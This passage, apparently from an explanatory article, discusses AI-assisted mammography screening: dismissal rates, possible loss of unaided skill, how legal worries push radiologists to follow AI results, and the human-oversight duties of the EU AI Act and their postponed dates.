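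Strict limits on missed cancers may reduce the number of mammograms that software can dismiss. When Shafie and colleagues required their system to keep 98% of cancers for human review, it could dismiss only 13 to 20% of mammograms from a Canadian programme, depending on where its training images came from. Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal in Germany, though the systems and their limits are not directly comparable.

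### Loss of skill

A radiologist who reads with AI for years may become worse at reading without it. The evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, not mammography. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before it became routine in their departments, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards.

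This is one before-and-after study, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs confirmation. In randomised trials, AI support raised adenoma detection, in one of them from 40.4% to 54.8%. Losing unaided skill matters most when the software is unavailable or wrong.

Screening services have reasons to check for the same effect. A radiologist in a MASAI-style service reads most low-scoring mammograms alone, with no AI mark to point out a cancer the software missed. In Aberdeen and London, the software could not process the mammograms of roughly one woman in ten, and these women still depend on human reading. A service could measure unaided skill by giving its readers a test set without AI before it adopts the software and every year afterwards.

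### Lawsuits and the record

Fear of legal trouble could also make radiologists more likely to follow the AI. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists reading chest X-rays that the hospital would keep the AI's result on file in some sessions and delete it in another. When the AI falsely reported an abnormality, the radiologists ordered needless follow-up scans in 86.0% of cases if they believed the result would be kept, and in 80.5% if they believed it would be deleted. Five radiologists read eight such cases, so the difference is about two decisions. For cancers that the AI falsely called normal, the gap was similar but could easily have been chance.

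The researchers assume that radiologists see agreeing with a recorded AI result as legally safer. They did not test how a court would rule, and no real lawsuit could follow from the experiment. If radiologists do reason this way, the effects on the three errors would differ. Dismissing a mark creates a record that a lawyer could use if cancer is found later, so radiologists have a reason to accept doubtful marks. When the AI does not mark a cancer, the record favours the radiologist, which makes it more comfortable to trust the absence of a mark.

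European panels still dismiss most AI flags despite such fears, though two or three people usually share each decision. An American radiologist who reads alone might feel more exposed. Dratsch's idea of making radiologists feel accountable could therefore backfire if they only have to justify disagreeing with the software. A service would also have to review some cases where they agreed with it.

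### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to certify the device, which is the case for most software that reads mammograms. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Makers must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

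The requirement for awareness is modest, since a video about AI's failings did not change how radiologists responded to wrong suggestions. The power to reverse an output helps mainly when the software has marked something, because a radiologist who has not noticed a cancer will not think of overruling a normal result. The article does not require anyone to measure how readers perform when the software is wrong, though a maker or hospital could use such tests to show that its oversight works.

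These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed that date. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for AI in products under the EU's safety legislation. It adds that the Act has a grace period for some existing systems, so the rules may apply even later to software that screening programmes already use. The Act covers the programmes in Sweden, Germany, Denmark and Hungary, but not those in Britain.
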